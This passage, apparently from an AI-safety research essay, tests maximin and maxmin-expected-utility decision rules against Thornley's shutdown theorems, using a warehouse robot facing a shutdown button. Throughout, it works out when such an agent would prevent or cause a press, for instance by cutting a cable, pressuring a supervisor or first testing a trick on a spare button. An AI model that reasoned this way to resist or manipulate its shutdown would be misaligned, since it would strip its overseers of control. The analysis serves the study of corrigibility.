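Pure maximin ranks lotteries by a single number, their worst-case value V, so an agent that uses it satisfies several of Thornley's conditions. It satisfies Completeness because any two numbers can be compared, and Transitivity because the ordering of numbers is transitive. It also satisfies Option Set Independence because a lottery's worst-case value doesn't depend on which other options are available. For example, the worst thing that could happen to a van on the hill road is the same whether or not a ferry is available.

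The Second Theorem therefore applies to this agent in full. So does the Third, if the agent's utilities satisfy Pareto Indifference and Patience, which concern what it values, not how it deals with chance. Judging by the worst case thus does nothing to make an agent neutral about shutdown. The fact-finder, for example, would still have a preference in at least 30 of its 36 pairs of trajectories.

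The First Theorem has four further conditions. Pure maximin is compatible with Backward Induction, which concerns how the agent predicts its later choices, and with Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, which concerns its utilities. It also satisfies Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. If Robot is indifferent between the red van and the blue van, their worst outcomes are equally bad, so moving probability from one van to the other cannot change how bad the lottery's worst outcome is, even if one van's probability falls to zero.

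The remaining condition is Better Chances. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, and must choose between a probability p of X and a lower probability q of X, with Y otherwise. If p is less than 1, either option might produce Y, so both have the value V(Y) and the agent is indifferent. It prefers the higher probability only if p is 1. Because it never prefers the lower probability, it satisfies the weaker condition that Thorstad substitutes for Better Chances. But it fails the original condition, so the First Theorem does not apply to it.

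### The jump at certainty

Let shutdown be worth 0, and let continuing be worth 4 or 10 with equal probability. The agent prefers U to P, because the worst outcome if nobody presses the button is worth 4. With the usual press probabilities, an expected-utility agent values Prevent at 6.3, Leave at 3.5 and Cause at 0.7. A pure maximin agent values the same actions as follows, with two extra rows for actions that are certain to succeed.

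| Action | Chance of a press | Value if shutdown is worth 0 | Value if shutdown is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent, certain to work | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Prevent | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0 | 4 |
| Cause, certain to work | 1 | 0 | 5 |

When shutdown is worth 0, the agent is indifferent among the three ordinary actions, since any of them might end in shutdown. If Prevent is certain to work, it is worth 4, and the agent will accept any loss smaller than 4 to choose it. So the agent would give up 3.9 to eliminate a one-in-a-trillion chance of a press, but nothing to reduce the chance from 90% to one in a trillion.

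Raising the value of shutdown to 5 reverses the agent's preference between P and U, because continuing might yield only 4. The agent now strictly prefers Cause, but only if Cause is certain to work, and it will give up any amount of utility less than 1 to choose it. An expected-utility agent with the same utilities would value continuing at 7 and choose Prevent.

The agent would be indifferent between all five rows only if shutdown were worth exactly 4. If interfering lowers every outcome by k, the agent leaves the button alone as long as shutdown is worth between 4 − k and 4 + k. Designers would again have to match the value of shutdown to a value that changes with the agent's prospects, which is now the worst result of continuing rather than the average.

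The jump between the first two rows breaks the Archimedean axiom, one of the standard conditions behind expected utility. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) explains that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, the axiom requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. Let A be a certain 10, B a certain 4, and C shutdown, which is worth 0. For a pure maximin agent, a mixture of A and C is worth 10 if shutdown is impossible and 0 otherwise, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

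Blume and colleagues mention an argument that theorists assume this axiom more for mathematical convenience than because people obey it, so breaking it need not count against maximin. But with a shutdown button, breaking the axiom makes the agent's behaviour depend on whether a probability is zero or merely tiny. Even if no sensible agent is ever certain that a press is impossible, a program can round a small probability down to zero, and Robot's model of the warehouse might contain no way to press a button whose cable Robot has cut. Either mistake would turn an indifferent agent into one that strictly prefers Prevent.

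### The case for ignoring probabilities

The people who developed maximin had reasons for ignoring probabilities. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) considers an agent choosing from a table with a row for each option and a column for each state, with no idea which column is the true one. It compares rules that ignore probabilities by the axioms they satisfy. Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) restates Milnor's result that maximin is the only rule that satisfies seven particular axioms.

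The familiar axioms among these require the agent to have a complete and transitive ranking, to keep its ranking of existing rows when new ones are added, and to prefer an option that does better in every state. A continuity axiom requires preferences to still hold when the utilities in the table approach a limit. Maximin satisfies it despite its jump at certainty, because that jump comes from changing probabilities and the table contains no probabilities.

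The other three are more distinctive. Symmetry makes the labels of the states irrelevant. Column duplication requires that splitting a state into two with identical results changes nothing. Convexity requires an even mixture of two options to be at least as good as either when the agent is indifferent between them.

Symmetry and column duplication, together with the more familiar axioms, imply that only the best and worst entries in a row can matter. Maskin credits Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) with a general theorem to this effect, and their *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* studies the same kind of agent. Convexity then makes the best entry irrelevant too. The rows (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) have the same best and worst entries, so the agent is indifferent between them. Mixing them evenly gives (0, 5, 5), which must be at least as good as either, so lowering the best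 entry from 10 to 5 does not make the row worse. Repeating the step lowers it to 2.5 and then 1.25, and continuity extends the result to 0. If 0 stands for shutdown, it makes no difference how much the agent might achieve by staying on.

To apply this to Robot, suppose one of ten numbered tickets is drawn at random. Someone presses the button on ticket 1 if Robot chooses Prevent, on tickets 1 to 5 if it chooses Leave, and on tickets 1 to 9 if it chooses Cause. Prevent has a better result than Leave on tickets 2 to 5 and the same result on the others, so a stronger dominance axiom, called admissibility, would require Robot to prefer Prevent. Admissibility plays much the same role here as Better Chances does in the First Theorem, and maximin violates both.

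Less pessimistic rules can have this problem too. Leonid Hurwicz proposed ranking options by a weighted average of their best and worst outcomes. All three of Robot's actions have a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of 0, so an agent using this rule is indifferent between them however much weight it gives the best outcome. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) points out that the whole class of rules Hurwicz studied has this problem with dominance, and reports that Johan Gustafsson uses the problem to argue against column duplication.

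Column duplication seems the right axiom to question. It lets Robot merge tickets 2 to 5 into a single state, so the number of tickets no longer matters. Maskin thinks this axiom captures complete ignorance better than any other, and it is reasonable for an agent that has no idea how likely any state is. Arrow and Hurwicz did not even assume a fixed list of states. But Robot puts the chance of a press at 10% under Prevent and 50% under Leave, and an argument designed for complete ignorance gives it no reason to discard those figures.

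### What an indifferent agent does

An agent that is indifferent between Prevent, Leave and Cause has no reason either to interfere with its button or to leave it alone. Thornley's assumption about how preferences lead to choices rules out none of the three. If Robot picks one at random each night, it will interfere on average two nights in three. The chance that it leaves the button alone for ten nights in a row is about one in 59,000.

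*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) similarly objects that when designers keep an agent exactly indifferent by adjusting its reward for shutdown, the action it selects will often be undefined.

Small side effects can also break the tie. Suppose Robot will have delivered 20 boxes if someone presses the button at midnight. If trying to jam the button might fail and would slow Robot down to 19 boxes by then, Prevent is worth 19 and Leave is worth 20, so Robot strictly prefers Leave. But *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* observes that an AI system might find another use for the button's physical or computational resources. If Robot can repair a conveyor belt with wire from the button and deliver 21 boxes by midnight, it strictly prefers Prevent.

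The first of these cases helps anyone who wants to train Robot to dislike interfering. When Robot maximised expected utility, an aversion worth 40 boxes failed in an emergency in which it could deliver 500. A pure maximin Robot with the same aversion values Leave at 20 and Prevent at 20 − 40 = −20, and it would still choose Leave if the aversion were worth a single box. It interferes only if it can make a press impossible, which is worth 500 − 40 = 460. Pure maximin therefore partly solves the problem that an aversion might be too weak. It does not help if the aversion fails to cover every trick, since Robot would be indifferent to any trick that its training had missed.

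### Breaking the tie

When an agent's options have equally bad worst outcomes, a natural tie-break is to choose the option that makes the worst outcome least likely. If shutdown is worth 0, it is the worst outcome, and its probability is 0.1 under Prevent, 0.5 under Leave and 0.9 under Cause, so the agent reliably chooses Prevent. If shutdown is worth 5, the worst outcome is continuing and getting only 4, which has a probability of 0.45 under Prevent, 0.25 under Leave and 0.05 under Cause, so the agent reliably chooses Cause.

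This agent may also make greater sacrifices than an expected-utility agent. Suppose shutdown is worth 0, and Prevent lowers the chance of a press only from 50% to 49.9% while reducing the value of continuing to 1. The expected utility of Prevent is then about 0.5, compared with 3.5 for Leave. But the worst outcome is 0 either way and slightly less likely under Prevent, so the agent chooses Prevent. Blume and colleagues describe a similar policy for investors, which they take from the economist John Chipman. The investor first minimises the probability of ruin, and considers expected wealth only when that probability is the same for two options.

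Other ways of breaking the tie give the same result:

- **Expected utility.** Gilboa (1988), in *A Combination of Expected Utility and Maxmin Decision Criteria*, gives axioms for a rule that values an option more highly when either its minimum utility or its expected utility rises. Since all three actions have the same minimum, expected utility decides between them, and Prevent has the most.
- **The next-worst outcome.** Lexicographic maximin compares the worst outcomes, then the second-worst if those are equal, and so on. In the ticket example, Prevent and Leave are equally bad on their worst tickets. The second-worst ticket still leads to shutdown under Leave, but yields at least 4 under Prevent.
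- **Unequal weights.** Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, puts the worst outcome first by giving it infinite weight, but lets every other outcome count too. One version multiplies each step up in utility by −ln(1 − w), where w is the probability of getting at least that much. Above their shared worst outcome of 0, this gives about 12.8 for Prevent, 4.5 for Leave and 0.7 for Cause.

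Easwaran designed the last rule to respect stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every level of utility, it is at least as likely to reach that level. Prevent stochastically dominates Leave whenever shutdown is the worst outcome and interfering has no other effect. An agent that strictly prefers dominant gambles will therefore choose Prevent, however much priority it gives to the worst case.

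Maskin gives a further reason to think that lexicographic maximin is more than an arbitrary repair. He considers agents that satisfy admissibility, symmetry and a few other conditions, and whose choices depend only on their ranking of outcomes. Such an agent must either use lexicographic maximin or always act as if the best will happen.

Designers could instead tell the agent to break ties by choosing Leave. But this amounts to training a very weak aversion to button manipulation, and they would still have to teach the agent what counts as Leave.

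### When every plan might fail

A pure maximin agent without a tie-break would not be much use in the warehouse. Robot chose the railway because that plan had the best worst outcome. But if a power cut could keep every box in the building, the van, the split load and the railway all have a worst outcome of 0, so Robot is indifferent between them and doing nothing all night. It would also be indifferent between a van that breaks down one night in a hundred and one that breaks down ninety-nine nights in a hundred.

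The power cut should be irrelevant because it affects every plan equally. Maximin violates Maskin's axiom for this idea, which says that adding a state in which all the options have the same result should not change the agent's choice.

An early shutdown can have the same effect as the power cut. Suppose that, whatever Robot does, people might press the button before the first load leaves, and that no outcome is worse than being shut down with no boxes delivered. Then every plan has the same worst outcome, so letting people press the button at any time during the night would leave Robot with no reason to do its job.

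Suppose we repair this by having Robot ignore any state in which all its options have the same result. It then ignores the power cut and chooses the railway again. But ticket 1 leads to a press under Prevent, Leave and Cause alike, so Robot ignores it too. On the remaining tickets, Prevent never leads to a press and is worth 4, while Leave and Cause are still worth 0. Robot therefore prefers Prevent, which means the repair makes it shutdown-averse as well as competent.

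*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) raises another possibility by dropping the assumption in Milnor's proof that the same range of results is possible in every state. Its example is a firm that always does worse in a recession than in a boom. One option pays 0 in the recession and 20 in the boom, and another pays 1 in the recession and 10 in the boom. Maximin selects the second. But when the ranges of results in the two states do not overlap, all seven axioms also permit the firm to ignore the recession and choose the first.

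If being shut down is always worse than staying on, Robot could likewise choose between delivery plans as if nobody will press the button. But like an agent with Armstrong's correction, it would then have no reason to ensure that the machines it builds stop on command. The argument also doesn't cover cases where Robot can influence whether the button is pressed, because the same state (ticket 3, for example) then leads to shutdown if Robot chooses Leave and to continued work if it chooses Prevent.

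Designers could also make shutdown worth more than the worst result of working. If shutdown is worth 5 and the job might yield only 4, Robot's worst outcome comes from the job, so it has a reason to look for plans with a better worst outcome. But making a press certain is usually much easier than making one impossible, because an agent that can reach its button can simply press it. Robot would take a certain 5 over a job that might yield 4, so it would switch itself off before starting the job.

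## Maxmin expected utility tested against the theorems' conditions

Pure maximin escapes the First Theorem by ignoring probabilities, but this would also make it very bad at practical tasks such as running a warehouse. Maxmin expected utility looks like a better candidate because it keeps whatever probabilities the agent has and gives up part of the independence condition of expected utility theory. Better Chances is closely related to independence, so an agent that gives up enough of independence might also give up Better Chances.

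Nobody appears to have published a proof connecting Thornley's theorems to maxmin expected utility, so the derivations below are original and use the axioms and definitions from the papers on each. The closest published work is *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, which proves a version of Thornley's result in a different setting. It treats each option as a pair, whether to shut down and what else to do, and assumes that preferences about either part do not depend on the other, so the utilities of the two parts add up. Such an agent can always respect a person's wishes about shutdown only if the value it places on shutdown depends on what the person has said. But the paper assumes an agent that maximises expected utility without taking a minimum over priors.

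### The six axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler use Anscombe and Aumann's setting, in which an act assigns a lottery to each state. We mix two acts by mixing their lotteries state by state. For example, an even mixture of Robot's van and railway plans gives a fair coin toss between 100 and 35 boxes if the hill road is open, and between 0 and 35 if it is flooded.

The axioms concern an agent's preferences over all such acts:

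- Weak order: the preferences are complete and transitive.
- Certainty-independence: the agent prefers f to g if and only if it prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, for any constant act h.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers f to g and g to h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of f and h is worse than g.
- Monotonicity: if f gives a lottery at least as good as g's in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
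- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, then any mixture of them is at least as good as f.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

(Thorstad uses the name "Monotonicity" for his version of Better Chances, which is a different condition.)

Gilboa and Schmeidler regard all of these as fairly standard except certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. The usual independence axiom is like certainty-independence but allows h to be any act. They object that it ignores hedging, which means combining two acts with uncertain outcomes so that one does well when the other does badly.

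For the urn with between 30 and 70 black balls, a bet on black is worth 0.3 to the cautious agent, so it prefers a ticket with a known 35% chance of winning. Now suppose we toss a fair coin, and the agent keeps its chosen option on heads but gets a bet on red on tails. If it chose black, it wins with a probability of exactly one half, however many black balls there are, so this mixture is worth 0.5. Replacing the bet on black with the ticket lowers the value to 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.325. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with black, although it preferred the ticket to black alone, and this reversal violates the usual independence axiom.

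If tails instead gives the agent a known 20% chance of winning, the preference doesn't reverse: the mixture with the ticket is worth 0.275 and the mixture with black is worth 0.25. A constant act can't offset anything, because it does equally well in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people find it easier to picture a mixture with a constant act, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences when they consider one.

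### From the axioms to the minimum

The representation theorem states that an agent satisfies weak order, certainty-independence, continuity, monotonicity and uncertainty aversion if and only if it ranks acts by

V(f) = min over π in C of Σ π(s) · u(f(s)),

for some utility function u and some non-empty, closed and convex set of priors C. (The letter π stands for a prior here, since p will be needed for the probability of a press.) The function u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, and C is unique exactly when the agent also satisfies non-degeneracy.

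It is easy to check that any agent using the formula satisfies the axioms. Deriving the formula from the axioms is harder, and the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Consider only constant acts. If f, g and h are all constant, certainty-independence is just ordinary independence, so the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern supplies a utility function u. When nothing ambiguous is at stake, then, the agent maximises expected utility.
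2. Take any other act f. It is no better than the best lottery it might give and no worse than the worst. By continuity, some mixture of those two lotteries is exactly as good as f. Let V(f) be the utility of that mixture. Monotonicity ensures that V(f) depends only on the list of utilities that f gives in the various states.
3. By certainty-independence, doubling every number in the list doubles V, and adding 3 to every number adds 3 to V. By uncertainty aversion, if we average two lists, the V of the result is at least the average of the two original Vs.
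4. For each list, a separation theorem from geometry then gives a set of weights with two properties. The weighted average of that list equals its V, and the weighted average of any other list is at least as high as that other list's V. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they are probabilities. C consists of all the priors found in this way, together with their mixtures and limits.

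Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent values the lists (10, 2) and (2, 10) at 4.4 each. The weights for (10, 2) are 0.3 on A and 0.7 on B, since 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. The weights for (2, 10) are reversed. If no other list has more extreme weights, C contains every prior that gives A a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. No single prior could produce both values, because the expected values of the two lists average 6 under any one prior.

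*Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations* (Ball, 2023) gives a shorter proof with the same structure. It writes certainty-independence as an equation in which the value of a mixture of any act with a constant equals the same mixture of their values. This equation settles the question about the shutdown button, but we first need to describe the button in terms of acts.

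### Turning Thornley's lotteries into acts

Thornley's model gives the agent a single lottery over trajectories for each action, so it cannot represent ambiguity. An agent with a set of priors might instead have a different lottery for each way the world could be, and no single way to weigh them against each other.

The word "state" also causes confusion here, as Thornley notes. His states are conditions of the environment at a particular time, such as someone having just pressed the button. The states in Gilboa and Schmeidler are ways the whole world might be for all the agent knows. These are called ambiguous states below.

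We can then recast his model as follows.

- In each ambiguous state s, the unpressed prospect is a lottery U(s) over trajectories, and the pressed prospect is a lottery P(s). So U and P are now acts. Thornley's own lotteries are the special case of constant acts.
- The probability of a press is f under Prevent, g under Leave and h under Cause, in every ambiguous state. The press is therefore an ordinary risk inside the lottery, and whether it happens tells the agent nothing about which ambiguous state it is in.
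- The agent's choice between Prevent, Leave and Cause doesn't affect the set of priors. Nor does it affect, in any ambiguous state, what would follow a press or what would follow if nobody pressed the button.

Prevent is now the act that gives fP(s) + (1 − f)U(s) in each ambiguous state s. Leave and Cause are defined the same way, with g and h respectively in place of f. If there is only one ambiguous state, this reduces to Thornley's model.

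We must also assume that shutdown is a constant act, meaning that P has the same utility, u(P), in every ambiguous state. This fits Thornley's model quite well because his trajectories end when someone presses the button. If Robot shuts down at midnight after delivering 20 boxes in town, its utility is the same whether or not the hill road is open. The assumption is less natural for an agent that cares about what happens after it has been switched off. If Robot wants the clinic to get its medicine, no matter who delivers it or how, then the utility of shutdown is ambiguous too.

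### Mixing in a shutdown

Let p be the probability of a press. The value of an action is then

V = min over π in C of Σ π(s) · [(1 − p) · u(U(s)) + p · u(P)].

The term p · u(P) is the same in every ambiguous state, so its weighted average is p · u(P) on every prior and we can take it outside the minimum. The factor 1 − p is also the same in every state and is never negative, so we can take that outside too. What remains inside is the definition of V(U), which gives

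V = (1 − p)V(U) + p · u(P).

The prior that is least favourable to U is also least favourable to the mixture for every value of p, so the agent need not change priors when a chance of shutdown is added. The mixture's value is given by the ordinary expected-utility formula, with V(U) in place of the expected utility of U.

The same result follows directly from the axioms. Let x be a constant act that the agent finds as good as U. By certainty-independence, the agent remains indifferent if we replace a share p of each with shutdown. The mixture of x and shutdown is constant, and the agent evaluates constant acts by expected utility. Since the utility of x is V(U), both mixtures have value (1 − p)V(U) + p · u(P).

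This argument does not depend on uncertainty aversion. An optimistic agent that valued each act by its highest expected utility over C would satisfy the same formula, with a higher number in place of V(U). The agent's attitude to ambiguity affects how much continuing is worth to it, but not how it responds to the chance of a press.

The formula assumes that the hill road is already open or flooded when somebody decides whether to press the button, but for a constant shutdown it also holds if the decision comes first. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, argues that timing is crucial to hedging because randomising before the state is settled protects an agent less than randomising afterwards. Anscombe and Aumann had assumed that the agent would be indifferent between the two. With a constant shutdown, if the decision comes first, the agent has a probability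 p of getting something worth u(P) and a probability 1 − p of facing an act worth V(U), which again averages to (1 − p)V(U) + p · u(P).

### The First Theorem with a set of priors

Better Chances now follows for any choice between continuing and shutting down. The agent prefers U to P exactly when V(U) is greater than u(P). If one action has a press probability of p and another has a higher one, p′, then the first is worth more by

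(p′ − p) × (V(U) − u(P)).

Since p′ − p is positive, the expression is positive exactly when the agent prefers U to P. The agent therefore prefers a lower chance of a press if and only if it prefers to continue. This result is weaker than Thornley's condition, which covers every pair of lotteries and would have to cover every pair of acts in the new setting. But the proof of the First Theorem applies Better Chances only to U and P, so the weaker version is enough.

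Maxmin expected utility does violate another of Thornley's conditions, Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, which requires that if an agent is indifferent between two prospects, it is also indifferent to shifting probability from one to the other. The cautious agent is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red from the ambiguous urn, because it values each bet at 0.3. Shifting half of the probability from the bet on black to the bet on red raises the value to 0.5. The condition rules out this kind of gain from hedging, which uncertainty aversion permits.

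The original proof uses the condition only to swap versions of U and P that differ in which action they record. Monotonicity can do the same job. The repaired proof goes like this:

1. In any given ambiguous state, U(Prevent) and U(Leave) give the same probabilities to trajectories that match in everything except what the agent did to the button. By Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, matching trajectories have equal utility. So the two lotteries have equal expected utility in that state.
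2. This is true in every ambiguous state. By monotonicity, U(Prevent) is at least as good as U(Leave), and U(Leave) is at least as good as U(Prevent), so the agent is indifferent between them. The same goes for the different versions of P.
3. Now compare Prevent with a mixed act that has the same low chance of a press, f, but records the agent as having chosen Leave. In each ambiguous state they again have equal expected utility, so by monotonicity the agent is indifferent between them.
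4. The rest of the original proof goes through as before, with the restricted version of Better Chances. The agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers U to P, and Cause if it prefers P to U.

Monotonicity applies here because the prospects being swapped are equally good in every ambiguous state. The bets on black and red are equally good overall, but black does well in the states where red does badly, so monotonicity implies nothing about a mixture of them.

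The remaining conditions are compatible with maxmin expected utility. V(f) depends only on the act and the set of priors, so it satisfies Option Set Independence. Backward Induction is also compatible when there is a constant shutdown. If the agent has two plans to choose from after midnight, the plan it would choose then is also the one it would want to commit to now, because (1 − p)V(U) + p · u(P) rises with V(U) whenever p is less than 1.

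### How caution moves the threshold

Suppose continuing is worth 10 to Robot if the hill road is open (state A) and 2 if it is flooded (state B). Tonight's forecasts put the probability of A between 0.3 and 0.7. The least favourable prior gives A a probability of 0.3, so V(U) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. An expected-utility agent that used the midpoint, 0.5, would value U at 6.

With the usual press probabilities, the two agents value the actions as follows.

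| Action | Chance of a press | Cautious agent, shutdown worth 0 | Midpoint agent, shutdown worth 0 | Cautious agent, shutdown worth 5 | Midpoint agent, shutdown worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 3.96 | 5.4 | 4.46 | 5.9 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.6 | 4.94 | 5.1 |

When shutdown is worth 0, both agents choose Prevent, and so interfere with the button. The cautious agent would give up to 1.76 to move from Leave to Prevent, while the midpoint agent would give up to 2.4.

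When shutdown is worth 5, the midpoint agent still chooses Prevent but the cautious agent chooses Cause. Continuing might be worth much more than 5, but on the least favourable prior it is worth less. Shutdown is worth 5 on every prior, so it attracts the cautious agent for the same reason as the railway plan in the warehouse example, whose result didn't depend on the weather.

When shutdown has a fixed value, ambiguity aversion can only make an agent less inclined to resist shutdown and more inclined to seek it. The expected utility of U under any prior in C is at least V(U), because V(U) is the minimum over those priors. So if the cautious agent prefers to continue, every expected-utility agent with a prior in C does too, and some of those agents may prefer to continue even when the cautious agent would rather be off. This is not necessarily an improvement, because the cautious agent in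 the last example does not wait for people to decide that it should stop.

Caution also doesn't give designers more room for error. Suppose that interfering with the button lowers the value of continuing by 0.4 in both ambiguous states. The cautious agent then leaves the button alone if shutdown is worth between 3.5 and 4.5, and the midpoint agent does so if shutdown is worth between 5.1 and 6.1. Both ranges are 1 unit wide, so caution only moves the range down by 1.6, the difference between 6 and 4.4.

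To set the value of shutdown for an expected-utility agent, designers need to know what the agent expects from continuing. For the cautious agent, they also need to know its set of priors, which can change without any change in its best guess. Suppose shutdown is worth 5 and a new weather forecast narrows the probability of an open road from between 0.3 and 0.7 to between 0.4 and 0.6. The midpoint is still 0.5, so the midpoint agent values everything as before. But the cautious agent's V(U) rises from 4.4 to 5.2. It now values Prevent at 5.18, Leave at 5.1 and Cause at 5.02, so the forecast alone switches it from trying to get its button pressed to trying to stop anyone from pressing it.

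Maxmin expected utility avoids pure maximin's jump at certainty because the continuity axiom rules it out. When shutdown is worth 0, the cautious agent with a V(U) of 4.4 would give up at most 4.4 trillionths to eliminate a one-in-a-trillion chance of a press. This makes its behaviour more sensible and less dependent on rounding errors, but it also means every reduction in the chance of a press is worth something to an agent that prefers to stay on.

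These figures all assume that the agent assigns a definite probability to the press. If that probability is also ambiguous, the rule takes the minimum over its possible values as well, and the agent's priorities can change.

### The Second and Third Theorems

The weak order axiom is Transitivity and Completeness applied to acts, so the Second Theorem holds for all acts as well as for all lotteries. Suppose shutting down and continuing are both worth 4.4, so Robot is indifferent between them. If continuing then becomes 0.1 better in both ambiguous states, its value rises to 4.5 and Robot prefers it. The tie breaks as easily as it would for an expected-utility agent.

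The trajectories in the theorem's main example are all constant acts, so the set of priors doesn't affect how the fact-finding agent ranks them. The agent still has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

Shutdown is worth 5, while the expected value of U ranges from 4.4 to 7.6 across the priors in Robot's original set, so continuing is better under some priors and worse under others. An agent with these priors might reasonably have a preferential gap between shutting down and continuing, which is the kind of incompleteness that Thornley's own proposal for keeping agents shutdownable relies on. But maxmin expected utility leaves no gap here, because it values U at the minimum, 4.4, and so ranks it below shutdown.

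A large enough set of priors can reduce how many preferences the agent has, but only by making it indifferent to some of the things that would make it useful. If C includes a prior on which the hill road is certain to be flooded, continuing is worth 2 to Robot whether an open road would be worth 10 or 10,000. Robot is then indifferent between a good plan for an open road and a superb one, provided that they do equally badly in a flood. This doesn't contradict the Second Theorem, because the theorem applies to improvements that the agent prefers.

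The Third Theorem also carries over, because the trajectories it compares are constant acts too. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms do not make Pareto Indifference or Patience harder to satisfy.

That theorem doesn't fully determine what an agent would do, because interfering usually changes only the probability of a press. The formula for V fills part of this gap. If an action lowers the chance of a press by some amount, the agent will sacrifice up to that amount times the difference between V(U) and u(P). So the agent will give up a lot now to reduce the chance of a press if it is patient enough to care a great deal about its later achievements and their worst expected value is still well above the value of shutdown.

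### How much independence the argument needs

*Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors* (Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, 2000) derives the same decision rule in a setting where acts lead directly to prizes instead of lotteries. It helps show that the rule gives up independence except among acts that are affinely related. Requiring independence for all acts would give expected utility. Two acts are affinely related if one of them has the same utility in every state, or if multiplying one act's utility in every state by the same positive number and adding the same constant gives the other's.

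The formula works for any unpressed prospect when shutdown has a constant value, because a constant is affinely related to every prospect. It also works in some cases where shutdown is ambiguous. Suppose that being shut down at midnight leaves Robot with half of what it would have achieved by morning, so that P is worth 5 if the road is open and 1 if it is flooded. P and U then have the same least favourable prior, and V(P) is 2.2. An even chance of a press gives 7.5 or 1.5, and its lowest expected utility is 3.3. This is halfway between V(U), which is 4.4, and V(P), as Better Chances requires. The agent chooses Prevent, just as it would if shutdown were worth a fixed 2.2.

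Maxmin expected utility seems hard to defend without also defending its preference for hedging, which can lead an agent to violate Better Chances. The case for ambiguity aversion is that people may reasonably value a hedge. But a chance of being shut down is not a hedge if shutdown is worth the same in every state, or worth most in the states where continuing is also worth most. In those cases, even someone who accepts all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's objections to the usual independence axiom has no reason to expect the agent to violate Better Chances.

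Better Chances does not follow from the weaker version of certainty-independence satisfied by variational preferences, a broader family of rules that Ball also considers. That version lets us replace one constant act in a mixture with another only if we keep the proportions the same, but Better Chances is about changing the proportions. With maxmin expected utility, by contrast, the formula can fail only when shutdown is itself ambiguous, for instance if it turns out best in the states where continuing turns out worst.

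## Whether worst-case reasoning makes an agent fixate on shutdown

An agent that judges options by their worst case might give up far too much to control its shutdown button, simply because shutdown is the worst outcome it can foresee. We can measure this by the most utility the agent would give up, whatever happens afterwards, to control the button instead of leaving it alone. The agent fixates on shutdown to the extent that this amount is higher than it would be for an expected-utility agent with the same goals.

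When the probability of a press was definite and only the road was ambiguous, the cautious Robot would give up less to prevent a press than the midpoint agent would (1.76 against 2.4). If worst-case reasoning makes an agent fixate on shutdown, the cause must be ambiguity about the press itself or about what else could go wrong.

### When nobody knows how likely a press is

Suppose continuing is worth 10 to Robot and shutdown is worth 0. A new supervisor is on duty, and Robot's priors put the chance of a press between 0.1 and 0.6 if it leaves the button alone. A cautious agent uses the least favourable prior, 0.6, and values leaving the button alone at 0.4 × 10 = 4. An agent that uses the midpoint, 0.35, values it at 6.5. Both value an action that is certain to prevent the press at 10, so the cautious agent would give up as much as 6 units of value to take that action, and the midpoint agent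 as much as 3.5.

Other ways of interfering give different results.

| Action | Possible chances of a press | Value to cautious agent | Value to midpoint agent | Cautious agent's price | Midpoint agent's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.1 to 0.6 | 4 | 6.5 | | |
| Make a press impossible | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Halve the chance, whatever it is | 0.05 to 0.3 | 7 | 8.25 | 3 | 1.75 |
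| Lower the chance by 0.05, whatever it is | 0.05 to 0.55 | 4.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Settle the chance at 0.35 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Try an unreliable trick | 0 to 0.7 | 3 | 6.5 | none | 0 |

The cautious agent considers only the highest chance in each range, while the midpoint agent considers the middle. The difference between the most each agent would give up for an action is therefore 10 times the amount by which the action reduces half the range's width. Making a press impossible reduces the half-width from 0.25 to 0, so the cautious agent would give up 2.5 more. Lowering every possible chance by 0.05 doesn't change the width, so both agents would give up the same amount.

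So the cautious agent gives up extra utility to make a press more predictable, but not to make it less likely. It would give up 2.5 to settle the chance of a press at 0.35, while the midpoint agent would give up nothing for this. Some ways of making a press more predictable are harmless, such as asking the supervisor what her policy is. Others, such as pressuring her to adopt a fixed policy, would interfere with people's control of the button.

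The last row of the table is more encouraging. Robot could cut a cable, which might make a press impossible but might also alarm the supervisor and raise the chance of a press to 0.7. The cautious agent does not cut the cable, and would not even for a side benefit worth 0.9. The midpoint agent is indifferent, so any side benefit would make it cut the cable.

This protection lasts only as long as the agent is unsure what its interference will do. The trick in the table deters the agent because it backfires in some state. If a trick does at least as well as leaving the button alone in every ambiguous state, monotonicity implies that the cautious agent considers it at least as good. The powerful agents Thornley has in mind will presumably be good at predicting what their interference will do. An agent that could first test the trick on a spare button might resolve the ambiguity and then use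 the trick.

Ambiguity about whether the button will be pressed also makes a shutdown-seeking agent willing to give up more to guarantee shutdown. If shutdown is worth 12 and continuing is worth 10, the worst case is the lowest chance of a press, 0.1. The cautious agent therefore values leaving the button alone at 10.2 and would give up as much as 1.8 to make shutdown certain, while the midpoint agent would give up at most 1.3.

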